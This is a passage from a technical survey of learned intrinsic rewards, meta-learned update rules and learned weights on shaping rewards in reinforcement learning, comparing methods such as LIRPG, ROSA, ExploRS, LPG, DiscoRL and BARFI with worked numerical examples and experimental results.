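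They also trained the policy on the intrinsic reward alone. The designer's reward still trained the reward network but no longer entered the policy update directly. The agents did about as well as with both rewards on three tasks, worse on Hopper, and better on HalfCheetah. A live bonus alone could not have taught these agents to move forward, so the learned reward must have contained much of the information about the task.

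Removing the designer's reward may have made so little difference partly because of how the rewards were scaled. In the MuJoCo experiments, λ was 1, but Zheng and colleagues multiplied the designer's reward by 0.01. A designer's reward of 5 would count as 0.05, while the intrinsic reward could be as large as 1, so the agents trained on both rewards may already have been following mainly the learned one.

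A potential could not replace the designer's reward in this way, because shaping rewards alone cancel out and give every policy the same return. A potential can guide an agent towards a goal, but the designer's reward still has to define that goal. An unrestricted reward can both define the goal and guide the agent towards it, so an error in it can change what the agent is trying to do.

The experiments show that an intrinsic reward can help when environment rewards are delayed. They did not include a learned potential, a natural comparison because it can also give feedback between environment rewards, so they leave open whether the intrinsic reward needs to be unrestricted. Each intrinsic reward was also tested only in the run that produced it, whereas later methods learn a reward over many lifetimes.

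### Later comparisons

*Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) offers the closest later comparison with a learned potential. Its method, ROSA, trains two agents together, a Controller that performs the task and a Shaper that can add to the Controller's reward. At each state, the Shaper chooses a number c and decides whether to add a shaping reward. If it does, the Controller receives γc' − c on top of the designer's reward, where c' is the number for the next state. This has the same form as shaping with a potential that changes during learning. The Shaper maximizes the Controller's reward plus a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, minus a penalty each time it switches the shaping on.

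Mguni and colleagues compared ROSA with LIRPG, plain PPO and several other methods on tasks with sparse rewards. ROSA clearly beat the best competitor on the Atari game Gravitar and on a version of pole balancing that gives a penalty only when the pole falls. It matched the best competitor on Super Mario and on Solaris, another Atari game. Only ROSA learned to reach the goal in a maze of two rooms joined by a gateway. The paper reports these results as learning curves, without numerical scores for LIRPG.

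These curves do not isolate the effect of the potential form, because ROSA also gives a bonus for unfamiliar states. The bonus encourages exploration, which matters a great deal when rewards are sparse, and LIRPG has no special means of encouraging it. In a separate test on a 25 × 25 grid, ROSA without the bonus still beat plain PPO, but that test did not include LIRPG. ROSA also needed tuning for each environment, because it lost much of its benefit when the switching cost was outside a fairly narrow range.

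It is also unclear whether the ROSA agents received true potential-based shaping. Mguni and colleagues prove policy invariance by showing that the shaping terms cancel when summed, but their listed settings use 0.95 for γ in the shaping reward and 0.99 for the agent's discount factor. If a state is assigned the number c, entering it adds 0.95c and leaving it subtracts 0.99c after discounting, so a penalty of about 4% of c remains. The proof also requires this number to be zero whenever the shaping switches on or off, and the published pseudocode has no step that ensures this.

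Devidze examined exploration directly. LIRPG multiplies its reward update by the designer's return, so the intrinsic reward does not change if every episode returns zero. Potentials learned from value estimates on the same task have the same problem.

Devidze's main example is a chain of states with the goal 20 steps to the right of the start and 40 more states to the left. Only moving right at the goal gives a reward, which is 1, and each episode lasts 40 steps. An agent that moves at random would get this reward in about one of every 1,500 episodes. For a simplified learner on a chain of this size without random slips, Devidze proved the following bounds on the number of steps needed to learn the optimal policy.

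| Added reward | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| None | At least 524,288 on average |
| Learned intrinsic reward | At least 524,288 on average |
| Exploration bonus | 1,240 |
| Both | At most 62 |

Using the learned reward alone has the same lower bound as adding no reward, because the learned reward can't help until the agent has found the goal. Once an exploration bonus has led the agent to the goal, the learned reward makes it return much sooner. Devidze's method, ExploRS, combines the learned reward with an exploration bonus for each state that is proportional to 1/√N, where N is roughly the number of earlier visits to similar states.

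In experiments with 20 runs per setting, ExploRS did better than a version of LIRPG on the chain, on a grid of rooms and on a task of finding the right key before going to a goal. Some variants of these tasks also had distractor states with a reward of 0.01. On the chain, the distractor could cause the LIRPG version to fail or settle on a poor policy, as one would expect if the outer loop's training data contained the 0.01 reward many times and the reward of 1 rarely or never.

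However, Devidze tested a version that replaces the original meta-gradients with the simplified gradient above, changed so that the learner considers all later rewards instead of only the next one. The argument about zero returns also applies to the original algorithm, but the measured results may not. Devidze presents those results only as plots.

More recent benchmark studies tend to use LIRPG's successors as baselines. *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares its method with ten others, including ROSA and ExploRS, on tasks that give a reward of 1 only for reaching the final objective. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) includes ExploRS among its six baselines. Neither tests LIRPG, so neither provides evidence of how its original meta-gradient would perform against a learned potential.

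## Intrinsic rewards learned over many lifetimes

LIRPG's outer loop optimizes only the return of the policy after the latest update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) went back to the original optimal reward problem, in which a reward is judged by the return an agent collects over its whole lifetime.

A lifetime here is a fixed number of episodes, between 50 and 5,000, in which one agent learns. At the start of each lifetime, the program samples a task and gives the agent a random policy. At the end it discards the agent and keeps only the reward function. The outer loop maximises the lifetime return, which is the designer's return summed over all the episodes:

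J(η) = 𝔼[Σ γᵗ rₜ₊₁], summed over every step t of the lifetime.

Here r is the designer's reward, η stands for the parameters of the intrinsic reward, and the average is over tasks and starting policies.

One experiment, Random ABC, shows why this objective differs from the return of a single episode. A room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one of them. For each lifetime, the program draws the reward for A uniformly from −1 to 1, for B from −0.5 to 0 and for C from 0 to 0.5. In a single episode the best choice is C, which gives 0.25 on average, while A gives 0. But an agent that tries A and C once each and then keeps to the better one earns about 0.40 on average in every later episode. Over 50 episodes, without discounting, this strategy collects about 19, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C.

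### A reward that depends on the agent's history

To reward such a strategy, the reward function has to keep track of what the agent has already tried. Zheng and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which keeps an internal memory as it processes a sequence. At each step, the network takes in the new state, the last action, the designer's reward and whether the episode has ended, and outputs one number as the intrinsic reward. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new lifetime begins.

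The policy trains only on the intrinsic reward that the network outputs. The designer's reward affects the policy only as one of the network's inputs. The policy depends only on the current state, so it has no record of earlier episodes except in its parameters.

The inner loop is the usual policy gradient, with returns that sum the intrinsic rewards to the end of the episode. The outer loop follows the same chain rule as LIRPG, but with the lifetime return in place of the episode's return:

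∇J(η) = 𝔼[Gₜ ∇_θ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ∇_η θₜ].

Gₜ is the designer's reward from step t to the end of the lifetime, and ∇_η θₜ is the effect of the reward's parameters η on the policy's parameters θ at that step. A reward given in episode 3 can still affect the policy in episode 900, so the exact gradient runs through every policy update in between. A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to store and differentiate, so the program cuts the calculation off after five updates.

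Cutting off the gradient would make the outer loop short-sighted if it also counted only the reward collected during those five updates. To avoid this, Zheng and colleagues trained a second recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to predict the designer's reward still to come from the history τ so far. The program replaces Gₜ with the next n rewards plus this prediction:

Gₜ ≈ rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(τₜ₊ₙ).

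An exploratory action that earns no immediate reward can get credit if it leads to a history from which agents usually do well. But the gradient still misses effects of the reward on the policy that take more than five updates to appear.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 per step in the outer loop, so a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 0.37 of its value. In Random ABC an episode lasts at most ten steps, so 100 steps cover at least ten episodes, which is enough to make trying A worthwhile.

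### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each of four small domains, running 64 lifetimes in parallel and updating the reward 200,000 times. They then used each reward to train new agents and averaged the results over 30 random seeds.

| Domain | Design | Episodes per lifetime | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Four rooms with one invisible goal cell, which moves only between lifetimes | 200 | Up to 100 |
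| Random ABC | A 5 × 5 room with three objects, whose rewards change only between lifetimes | 50 | Up to 10 |
| Key-Box | A key and three boxes, with the same reward ranges as in Random ABC | 5,000 | Up to 100 |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C give 1 and −1, and swap every 250 episodes; B always gives −0.5 | 1,000 | Up to 10 |

In Empty Rooms, the learned reward led agents to unvisited cells until they found the goal. After that, it rewarded going straight back, since each lifetime had only one goal. Agents learned faster with the learned reward than with the designer's reward alone or with a count-based bonus for rarely visited states. Both that bonus and ICM, a curiosity bonus based on prediction errors, kept drawing the agent elsewhere after it had found the goal.

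In Random ABC, agents came close to a hand-written strategy of trying A, then C, then the better of the two. In one lifetime, A, B and C were worth 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the agent had not yet tried in the second, and A from the third onward. Going to B earned a negative intrinsic reward in every episode, even the first, when the agent had no evidence about B, because the network had learned about B in earlier lifetimes.

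In Key-Box, the agent must also collect a key, which has a reward of 0, before it can open a box. The agent, the key and the boxes change position at the start of each episode, creating more than 3 billion possible states, too many for an agent to learn by visiting them all. Agents trained on the designer's reward never learned to open a box, while those trained on the intrinsic reward explored almost optimally.

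These comparisons give the learned reward an advantage, because the agents trained with other rewards carried nothing over from earlier lifetimes. In Random ABC, a new agent has at most 500 steps to learn, whereas the reward function was learned from roughly 250 million steps of other agents' experience. The results therefore show that a reward function can store this kind of knowledge, but not that the form of the reward made the difference. A potential meta-learned over many tasks, like that of Zou and colleagues, would have been a natural comparison, but Zheng and colleagues did not include one. In Empty Rooms, a potential that depended only on the agent's position would have had to average over all the possible goals and couldn't have changed as the agent ruled cells out.

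Zheng and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that received only the current step, performance dropped in every domain. When they kept the memory but had the outer loop maximise the return of each episode, performance dropped in every domain except Empty Rooms, probably because searching for the goal there carries no penalty and can earn reward within the same episode. In the other three domains, the agent may have to finish an episode with a bad object to learn its value, which is only a loss under the episode objective.

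### A penalty shortly before each swap

In Non-stationary ABC, agents trained on the learned reward recovered from each swap faster than the others, partly because the network receives the designer's reward as an input and can change the intrinsic reward soon after the agent finds that A has become bad. The intrinsic reward also changed before the swap. A few episodes before episode 500, going to the object that was still best, whether A or C, began to earn a negative intrinsic reward. The policy then became less deterministic, and the agent adapted quickly when the swap came.

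The swaps came at the same episodes in every lifetime, and the network's input marks the end of each episode, so the network had enough information to time the penalty. Penalising the best available behaviour could raise the lifetime return because of how a policy-gradient agent learns.

Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses only between A and C, and chooses A with probability p. The gradient of its expected reward is p(1 − p) times the difference between the two rewards. Before the swap, the agent has learned to choose A with probability 0.99. The swap makes A worth −1 and C worth 1, so the gradient is −2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about −0.02. With a step size of 0.1, the agent needs about 540 updates before it prefers C. At one update per episode, it would still prefer A when the next swap arrived 250 episodes later. If p is only 0.9 at the time of the swap, the agent needs about 66 updates.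 Lowering p to 0.9 reduces the expected reward from 0.98 to 0.80 in each of the few remaining episodes before the swap, but the agent soon makes up this loss by switching to C earlier.

Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in general in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*. They call a policy saturated when it puts nearly all its probability on a few actions, and they list sudden changes in the environment as one way a saturated policy becomes a bad one. Near saturation, the standard gradient estimate has both a mean and a variance close to zero, so noise does not move the agent away from those actions. They propose a different estimator that keeps some variance near saturation.

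A larger reward after the swap would also speed up recovery, but Zheng and colleagues limited the size of the intrinsic reward to about 1.57, so it could not grow enough to offset a very small p(1 − p). They also gave the policy a bonus for randomness five times as large as in the other domains, and the learned penalty was in addition to this bonus.

The rise in randomness before the swap fits the explanation. But the agents were not rerun without the penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the faster recovery came from the penalty and how much from the network's response after the swap.

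### What a fixed potential can do in the same task

A fixed potential over environment states cannot produce this change of preference in an agent that fully optimises its reward. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). Shaping therefore changes the returns from going to A and going to C by the same amount, so before the swap A stays ahead by exactly as much as under the designer's reward, in both episode 100 and episode 249. Adding the episode number to the state would not help, because the starting potential would still be the same for every choice in that episode. A nonzero potential on the objects could change the preference, as Grześ's counterexample shows, but a fixed one would change it in every episode, not just before a swap.

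The restriction to full optimisation matters for both the potential and the penalty. A potential can make a slow learner less committed for a while, for instance by changing its early value estimates, but nothing in a fixed potential would make this happen again before each swap. An agent that fully optimised the designer's reward in every episode would not need the penalty, since it would move to C as soon as the rewards changed. The penalty helps only because the agent unlearns slowly, so it is an example of a reward fitted to a bounded agent. A later section considers what happens if an expected swap never comes.

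A potential that depends on the agent's whole history is less restricted. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines such a potential φ and adds γφ(hₜ) − φ(hₜ₋₁) to the reward, where hₜ is everything the agent has observed up to step t. Suppose φ starts at zero and drops by 2 each time the agent reaches A in the last five episodes before a swap. Going to A then earns about 1 − 2 = −1 in that episode, so an agent that optimises one episode at a time will avoid it, just as it would under the learned reward.

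The policy invariance theorem still holds here, because the sum now runs over the lifetime rather than the episode. If the lifetime is endless, or the potential returns to zero at its end, the agent eventually gets the penalty back. An agent that planned over its whole lifetime would take this into account and keep going to A. Lidayan and colleagues treat a learning algorithm as a policy whose state includes the history. They proved the corresponding theorem, that shaping with any potential over histories leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged, and that no other form of added reward has this guarantee in all such problems.

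Their theorem is useful for the outer loop of meta-learning, which does optimise over lifetimes. In one experiment, each lifetime was ten pulls on two levers. One lever gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent did not know which was which. An outer loop trained a recurrent network to choose the pulls. At first the network switched levers too often, so Lidayan and colleagues gave the outer loop a hand-designed potential, the number of pulls so far on the first lever that had given a reward. Averaged over ten runs, this produced good agents sooner and still led to the optimal strategy. When they added the same number directly as a reward, the agents kept pulling whichever lever had given a reward first, even if it was the worse one, and never became optimal.

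### Moving the reward to other agents

Zheng and colleagues expected a reward to transfer better than a policy to an agent with a different body or way of learning, because a reward describes what is worth reaching rather than how to act. They tested this in Random ABC.

Zheng and colleagues first gave the intrinsic reward to new agents with different actions. Some had left and right swapped, as well as up and down, and others had four extra diagonal moves. Both kinds of agent still learned from the reward, although neither had been included in its training. Zheng and colleagues think this worked because the reward depends on changes of state, not on the actions that cause them. They then gave the reward to agents that used Q-learning. It helped these agents too, although it had been trained only on actor-critic agents, the family that includes A2C.

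The comparison included two meta-trained methods that transfer a policy, MAML and RL². MAML learns starting parameters intended to need only a few updates. RL² trains a recurrent policy over whole lifetimes so that it adapts to a new task through its memory. With the original actions, RL² did better than the learned reward. Both RL² and MAML performed well from the first episodes because they started with policies that could already move around the grid, whereas an agent with the learned reward started from a random policy. That agent eventually overtook MAML and came close to the final level of RL².

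The order changed when the actions were reversed. RL² and MAML did poorly because their policies were tied to the old meaning of each action. Neither policy could be used with the additional moves or in a Q-learning agent. A designer therefore has reason to transfer the policy if the kind of agent will always stay the same, and to consider the learned reward if it may change.

This advantage does not depend on leaving the reward unrestricted, since Zou and colleagues' potential also carried over to a new action space. In Random ABC, the reward mainly records which objects to try and which one turned out best, which is useful to almost any learner. Transfer is most doubtful for the Non-stationary ABC reward, because its penalty before a swap suits a particular weakness of policy-gradient agents. Zheng and colleagues did not test that reward on an agent without this weakness.

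### From learned rewards to learned update rules

The reward is only one part of a learning algorithm, and several of the same researchers went on to learn more of it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), replaced the whole update rule with a neural network, which they called the Learned Policy Gradient (LPG). The 2020 intrinsic reward changes the return used in the policy gradient but leaves the rule itself alone. In LPG, the network outputs the size of the change directly:

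change in θ ∝ π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ).

The number π̂ replaces the return. The agent also outputs a list of 30 numbers, y(s), for each state, and the second term moves it towards a target ŷ that the network supplies. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Oh and colleagues did not specify what y should mean. After training, y contained enough information to recover state values at several discount factors, so the rule had learned something like a value function.

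This network's inputs include the designer's reward, the probability of the chosen action, the agent's predictions, the discount factor and whether the episode has ended. None of its outputs is a reward. Because the network receives no observations of the environment, it can't store a fact such as "B is always bad", as the intrinsic reward did, but it can train agents in environments that look nothing like those it was trained in. Oh and colleagues meta-trained it in 15 toy environments and then used it on Atari games, where its agents scored above human level in 14 games. It beat A2C in most of the toy environments but did worse than A2C on Atari overall.

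LPG also changes the outer objective from the return summed over a lifetime to the return at its end. In principle, an agent can therefore explore without penalty as long as its final policy is good. In practice, LPG evaluates the return after every few updates, again because it cannot differentiate through a whole lifetime.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes a much larger version called DiscoRL. A "meta-network" uses each agent's predictions and the rewards from its environment to define the loss function that the agent minimises. The outer loop runs a large population of agents, each in its own environment, and adjusts the meta-network by meta-gradient to improve their performance. One learning rule, Disco57, was meta-trained on 57 Atari games and tested on other benchmarks without further meta-training. A second, Disco103,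 was also meta-trained on the environments of two of those benchmarks, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, including unseen ones, and that it improved as the number and variety of training environments increased.

In these methods, the environment supplies the reward, and the network learns how an agent should respond to it instead of learning the reward itself. This gives the network at least as much influence over behaviour as a learned reward would have, because it can make an agent respond weakly to some rewards or act on its own predictions. But there is no separate reward function to inspect or to give to an agent that learns in another way, as Zheng and colleagues did with their Q-learners. The policy invariance theorem also does not apply, because it concerns rewards added to a task and not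 the rule that learns from them.

Later work has mostly tested how far such rules generalise. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, applied DiscoRL's discovery method to 16 randomly generated neural environments instead of games, but did only one discovery run and could not tell whether longer training would produce a competitive rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests Disco103 in cooperative tasks where the agent's teammate is also learning, a less regular change than a swap every 250 episodes.

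Other researchers still produce rewards automatically. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) distinguishes learned update rules such as LPG and DiscoRL from Eureka, a system that generates the reward function as a program and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. There is little evidence on which part of the algorithm is best to learn. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons in this field.

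## Learning how far to trust a supplied shaping reward

A designer who knows what progress in a task looks like can reward it, but may misjudge the task or get the numbers wrong. For example, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded their simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal, and it rode in circles. One safeguard is to supply the designer's measure of progress as a potential. Another is to multiply the supplied reward by a weight that an outer loop learns from the designer's return.

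### A weight for every state and action

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, trained policies on the reward

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a).

Here r is the designer's reward, f is the supplied shaping reward, and z is a neural network that outputs a weight for f. A weight of 1 adds f in full, a weight of 0 removes it, and a negative weight reverses it. The inner loop trains the policy on the sum of r and the weighted f, and the outer loop adjusts z to raise the policy's return under r.

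With unlimited weights, the network has nearly the same freedom as LIRPG, because wherever the shaping reward f is not zero, it can produce any added reward g by outputting the weight g/f. Hu and colleagues allowed any weight in their CartPole experiments but limited it to between −1 and 1 in MuJoCo.

If φ stands for the parameters of the weight network, the outer gradient is

∇J(φ) = 𝔼[Q(s, a) ∇_φ log π(a|s)],

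where Q counts only the designer's reward. The difficulty is the second factor, because the weights affect the policy only through its training. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations.

Explicit mapping gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input. The program can then differentiate the policy with respect to the weights, but the gradient is useful only if the policy has learned to respond to them.

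Meta-gradient learning differentiates through the latest policy update, as LIRPG does. It uses LIRPG's formula, with f(s, a) ∇_φ z(s, a) in place of the gradient of the intrinsic reward.

Incremental meta-gradient learning also carries forward the effect of φ on all earlier updates. It needs the second derivatives of the policy, because a change in the old parameters also changes the next update.

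The single-decision task used to explain LIRPG shows how a weight can correct a bad reward. Action A earns a designer's reward of 1 and action B earns 0, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time. Suppose the supplied reward is 2 for B and 0 for A, and is multiplied by a single weight that starts at 1. Both step sizes are 1. The first policy update lowers the probability of A to 0.44. A smaller weight would have lowered it less, so the meta-gradient reduces the weight to 0.88. After five rounds the weight is 0.44 and the training reward for B is 0.88, which is finally less than A's reward of 1, but the probability of A has fallen to 0.34. After ten rounds the weight is negative, so the supplied reward now penalizes B.

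### Helpful, harmful and random rewards in CartPole

Hu and colleagues ran experiments on CartPole, a standard pole-balancing task. In one version the agent chose only the direction of each push, and in the other it also chose the force. The designer's reward was −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. The helpful shaping reward was 0.1 when the agent pushed towards the side the pole was leaning to. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, and each agent trained with PPO for 1.2 million steps, with 20 runs per setting.

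They compared the learned weights with adding the shaping reward in full and with dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), which converts a supplied reward into a potential. When the agent could choose only the direction, plain PPO levelled off at about 170 steps, and all the shaping methods came close to 200. When the force could vary, the differences were small. The learned weights rose from 1 to as much as 1.8, so the outer loop correctly gave a good reward more weight, but an agent could do equally well by adding the reward in full.

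The harmful reward gave the agent −0.1 whenever it reduced the pole's angle. Agents that received this reward in full did badly throughout training, and so did those using DPBA. When the agent could vary the force, explicit mapping reached 130 steps, while both meta-gradient methods came close to plain PPO's score of about 180. When the agent could choose only the direction, the meta-gradient methods beat plain PPO.

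They could beat it because the harmful reward was essentially the helpful one with its sign reversed, so a negative weight recovered the helpful reward. The learned weights did become negative. When Hu and colleagues trained new policies with these weights already in place, the policies learned faster and ended up better than plain PPO's.

Random shaping rewards between −1 and 1 are a harder case, because reversing them does not help. Learned weights did better than the baselines here too, but their best results were about 170 steps with variable force and 150 when the agent could choose only the direction. Plain PPO had reached about 180 and 170, so ignoring the random reward would have been better than learning how to use it.

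For the harmful and random tests, Hu and colleagues raised the learning rate of the weight network from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ so that the weights would move away from 1 quickly. A designer who does not know whether a reward is harmful would not know to make this change. The tests therefore show that the outer loop can correct a bad reward when someone has tuned it to do so, but not how well it would work at the original learning rate.

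When the supplied reward was entirely helpful or entirely harmful, the agent learned better and faster with a single weight for the whole task than with any of the other methods. Hu and colleagues therefore made a reward that was helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left. With this reward, the single weight did worse than the networks, which could learn different weights for different states.

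### A torque limit in MuJoCo

For five MuJoCo tasks, including Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, the supplied reward was

f(s, a) = w(0.25 − average torque),

where w was between 10 and 100, depending on the task. It discourages strong movements, which an agent often needs in order to move forward. The designer's reward was the standard one for each task. Agents trained for 3.2 million steps, or 4.8 million in Walker2d, with ten runs per setting.

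In Hopper, the two meta-gradient methods did far better than three baselines: adding the supplied reward in full, DPBA, and a method that treats the torque limit as a constraint. Explicit mapping also beat them. The Hopper agents first reduced their torque, as the supplied reward encouraged, then increased it again. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, the learned weights only slowed the fall in torque.

The published comparison consists of learning curves, and the baselines Hu and colleagues list do not include PPO without the torque reward. The comparison therefore shows that learned weights reduced the damage from a conflicting reward, but not that they removed it.

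### Implicit gradients

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, gave the outer loop more to adjust. Apart from a simpler version for MuJoCo, their training reward was

φ₁(s) + φ₂(s) r(s, a) + φ₃(s) f(s, a).

The first term is an intrinsic reward that does not depend on the supplied reward, the second can rescale the designer's reward, and the third weights the supplied reward. The method, BARFI, can also learn the inner loop's discount factor, and it penalises large values. An agent with a small discount factor does well only if good actions earn rewards promptly, so the penalty favours training rewards that give early guidance.

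LIRPG measures how the reward affects one policy update. BARFI instead estimates how the reward affects the policy on which the inner loop finally settles. At that point the policy update, Δ(θ, φ), is zero. If φ changes slightly, further training moves the policy parameters θ until the update is zero again, which gives

dθ/dφ = −H⁻¹K,

where H is the derivative of Δ with respect to θ, and K is its derivative with respect to φ. This is called an implicit gradient. The program does not need a record of the updates that led to the solution.

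Suppose the inner loop in the single-decision task also subtracts θ²/8 from its objective, which keeps θ from growing without limit. With the bad reward for B at full weight, training settles at θ = −0.84, where A has a probability of 0.30. Here H is −0.33 and K is −0.42, so dθ/dz is about −1.3. Lowering the weight by 0.1 would raise θ by about 0.13 once training settles again, but by only 0.04 after a single policy update with a step size of 1.

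Gupta and colleagues use penalties of this kind because a small change in reward often leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so the outer gradient would otherwise be zero. The formula also assumes that the inner loop has converged. In practice, they made 15 policy updates after each change of reward, starting from the previous policy because they expected the new solution to be nearby.

### Misleading rewards and a faulty potential

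Gupta and colleagues compared BARFI with adding the supplied reward in full and with adding a potential-style version of it. In CartPole, the supplied reward was 5 for choosing the same action as a well-tuned controller and −1 otherwise. The misleading version had the opposite signs. In mountain car, the designer's reward was 1 for reaching the top and 0 otherwise. The supplied reward favoured either pushing in the direction of motion, a good strategy, or high speed, which is only partly useful. The table gives the average designer's return, which is at most 500 in CartPole and 1 in mountain car.

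| Supplied reward | BARFI | Added in full | Potential-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good controller | 487.2 | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| CartPole, reversed | 475.5 | 9.0 | 500.0 |
| Mountain car, push with the motion | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain car, high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

Only BARFI did well in all four tests, although with the good controller it was slightly worse than adding the reward in full.

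The potential-style reward gave strange results in CartPole because it differs from ordinary potential-based shaping. The supplied reward f depends on the action, so Gupta and colleagues added γf(s', a') − f(s, a), which does not guarantee policy invariance. When these terms cancel over an episode, only −f(s, a) remains, where a is the action the agent has just chosen. The well-tuned controller's action therefore loses 5 and the other action gains 1, so training pushes the policy away from the good action. Reversing the supplied reward reverses this push, which explains why the misleading version produced a perfect score.

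The speed reward in mountain car is different because speed is part of the state and can serve as a potential, but the agent still never reached the top. A result from Gupta and colleagues could explain this. In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE, a potential lowers the return after every action in a state by the same amount, so it does not change the average update. On average, then, the agent learned as if its only reward were the one at the top, which it rarely or never reached.

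A potential can still change how noisy the updates are. In the single-decision task with both actions equally likely, the update is 0.5 after A and 0 after B, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.06. If the starting state has a potential of 0.5, both updates are 0.25 and the noise disappears. If the potential is 3, the updates are −1 and 1.5. The mean is still 0.25, but the variance is 1.56, 25 times as high as without shaping. So a poor potential can greatly slow a policy-gradient agent even though it doesn't change the mean update.

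In a grid test, the goal gave a reward of 100 and the supplied reward gave 50 for each visit to the centre. Agents that received both in full learned to circle the centre. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, entering the centre on every second step is worth about 2,500, far more than reaching the goal. BARFI learned a negative weight at the centre and reached the goal. A potential of 50 at the centre would also have removed the incentive to circle, as in the bicycle example.

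BARFI also handled a supplied reward that was misleading only in some places. This reward encouraged the agent to stay near the start but encouraged progress closer to the goal. BARFI learned weights that cancelled the reward near the start.

Gupta and colleagues ran their MuJoCo test on HalfCheetah, where the designer's reward was for forward movement and the supplied reward was a penalty on torque. All the methods learned with the standard penalty. In 15 runs with the penalty multiplied by four, only BARFI and a variant that differentiates through every inner update made progress.

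### Bad hints at the optimum and during learning

Potential-based shaping keeps a bad hint from harming an agent that finds the optimal policy. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) notes that this guarantee does not imply good performance, and reports that methods with invariance guarantees often do worse than training on the heuristic reward alone. It proposes requiring the final policy to earn at least as much designer's return as the policy trained with the heuristic reward. This requirement protects the gains from a good heuristic but is weak when the heuristic is bad.

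A learned weight can remove a bad hint from the training reward altogether, which a fixed potential cannot do. But, as with LIRPG, the outer loop learns nothing while every episode returns zero, and almost nothing when rewards are rare. If the policy in the single-decision task starts at θ = −5, it chooses A less than 1% of the time. The first correction to the weight is then about 0.00009, and at that rate the training reward would take more than 5,000 rounds to favor A. It would actually take longer, because the bad reward keeps making A less likely.

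A Q-learner can discard a bad potential without seeing the designer's reward. In the example of the dead-end room D, the agent learned to leave because nearly 5,000 steps went unrewarded.

Most of the tests of learned weights made the designer's reward easy for the agent to find. In Hu and colleagues' CartPole, an untrained agent drops the pole often and gets −1 each time. In the MuJoCo tasks, the designer's reward arrives at every step. Mountain car is harder, but agents that received the full speed reward still reached the top often enough to average 0.63, so even this imperfect shaping reward led them to the designer's reward, which an outer loop needs. None of these tests combines a strongly misleading shaping reward with a designer's reward that the agent almost never finds.

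A designer could also combine the two safeguards. If the supplied reward is a difference of potentials, multiplying it by a single number z gives shaping with the potential zΦ, so any fixed z leaves the optimal policy unchanged. An outer loop could reduce z if the potential slowed learning, provided the program handled the changing potential as Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires. With a separate weight for each state or action, the potential terms would generally no longer cancel. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report testing a single weight on a potential.

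### The cost of the outer loop

An outer loop requires determining how the training reward affects the policy, which a fixed potential does not. Bahrpeyma rates the training overhead as high for methods with an outer loop and low for potentials based on value estimates, though these ratings are qualitative judgements.

Hu and colleagues analyse how much computation each gradient takes for a policy with n parameters, a weight network with m parameters and a batch of N samples.

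| Approximation | Cost grows with |
|---|---|
| Explicit mapping | m |
| Meta-gradient learning | N(n + m) |
| Incremental meta-gradient learning | Nn³ |

With 1,000 policy parameters and a batch of 1,024 samples, Nn³ is about 10¹². For Humanoid, which has a large state description, Hu and colleagues had to use a smaller policy network for the incremental method and drop the second-derivative term.

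BARFI approximates the inverse of H with a short series (five terms in most reported settings), so its time and memory grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The variant that differentiates through every inner update needs more time and memory as the number of updates increases, and Gupta and colleagues do not recommend it. Their experiments took 15 to 16 CPU years in total (a CPU year is one processor thread running for a year), including 5 to 6 for HalfCheetah. This total does not show how much longer one BARFI run takes than one run without an outer loop.

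The outer loop also needs data. Hu and colleagues' algorithm collects one batch of experience to update the policy, then uses the updated policy to collect another batch for updating the weights. BARFI reuses old episodes for its policy updates but collects three new ones before each change of reward. It also begins with a warm-up of 30 to 150 episodes, during which the agent uses the supplied reward in full, even if it is misleading.

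Tuning requires additional runs. For the grid test, Gupta and colleagues list 14 settings for BARFI and four for plain REINFORCE. They found that the learning rates of the policy and the reward could strongly affect the result. They typically tried combinations of settings with about ten random seeds each, then narrowed the ranges and ran more. A designer with a single new task would have to do some of this search before knowing whether the supplied reward was worth using.

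## Converting an arbitrary reward into a policy-preserving one

Learned weights can reduce the harm from a bad reward, but they don't guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Several researchers have tried to get that guarantee by converting the reward instead. The designer supplies any reward, such as expert advice or a bonus for exploring, and a program converts it into a form that still guides the agent without changing the optimal policy.

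### Learning a potential from advice

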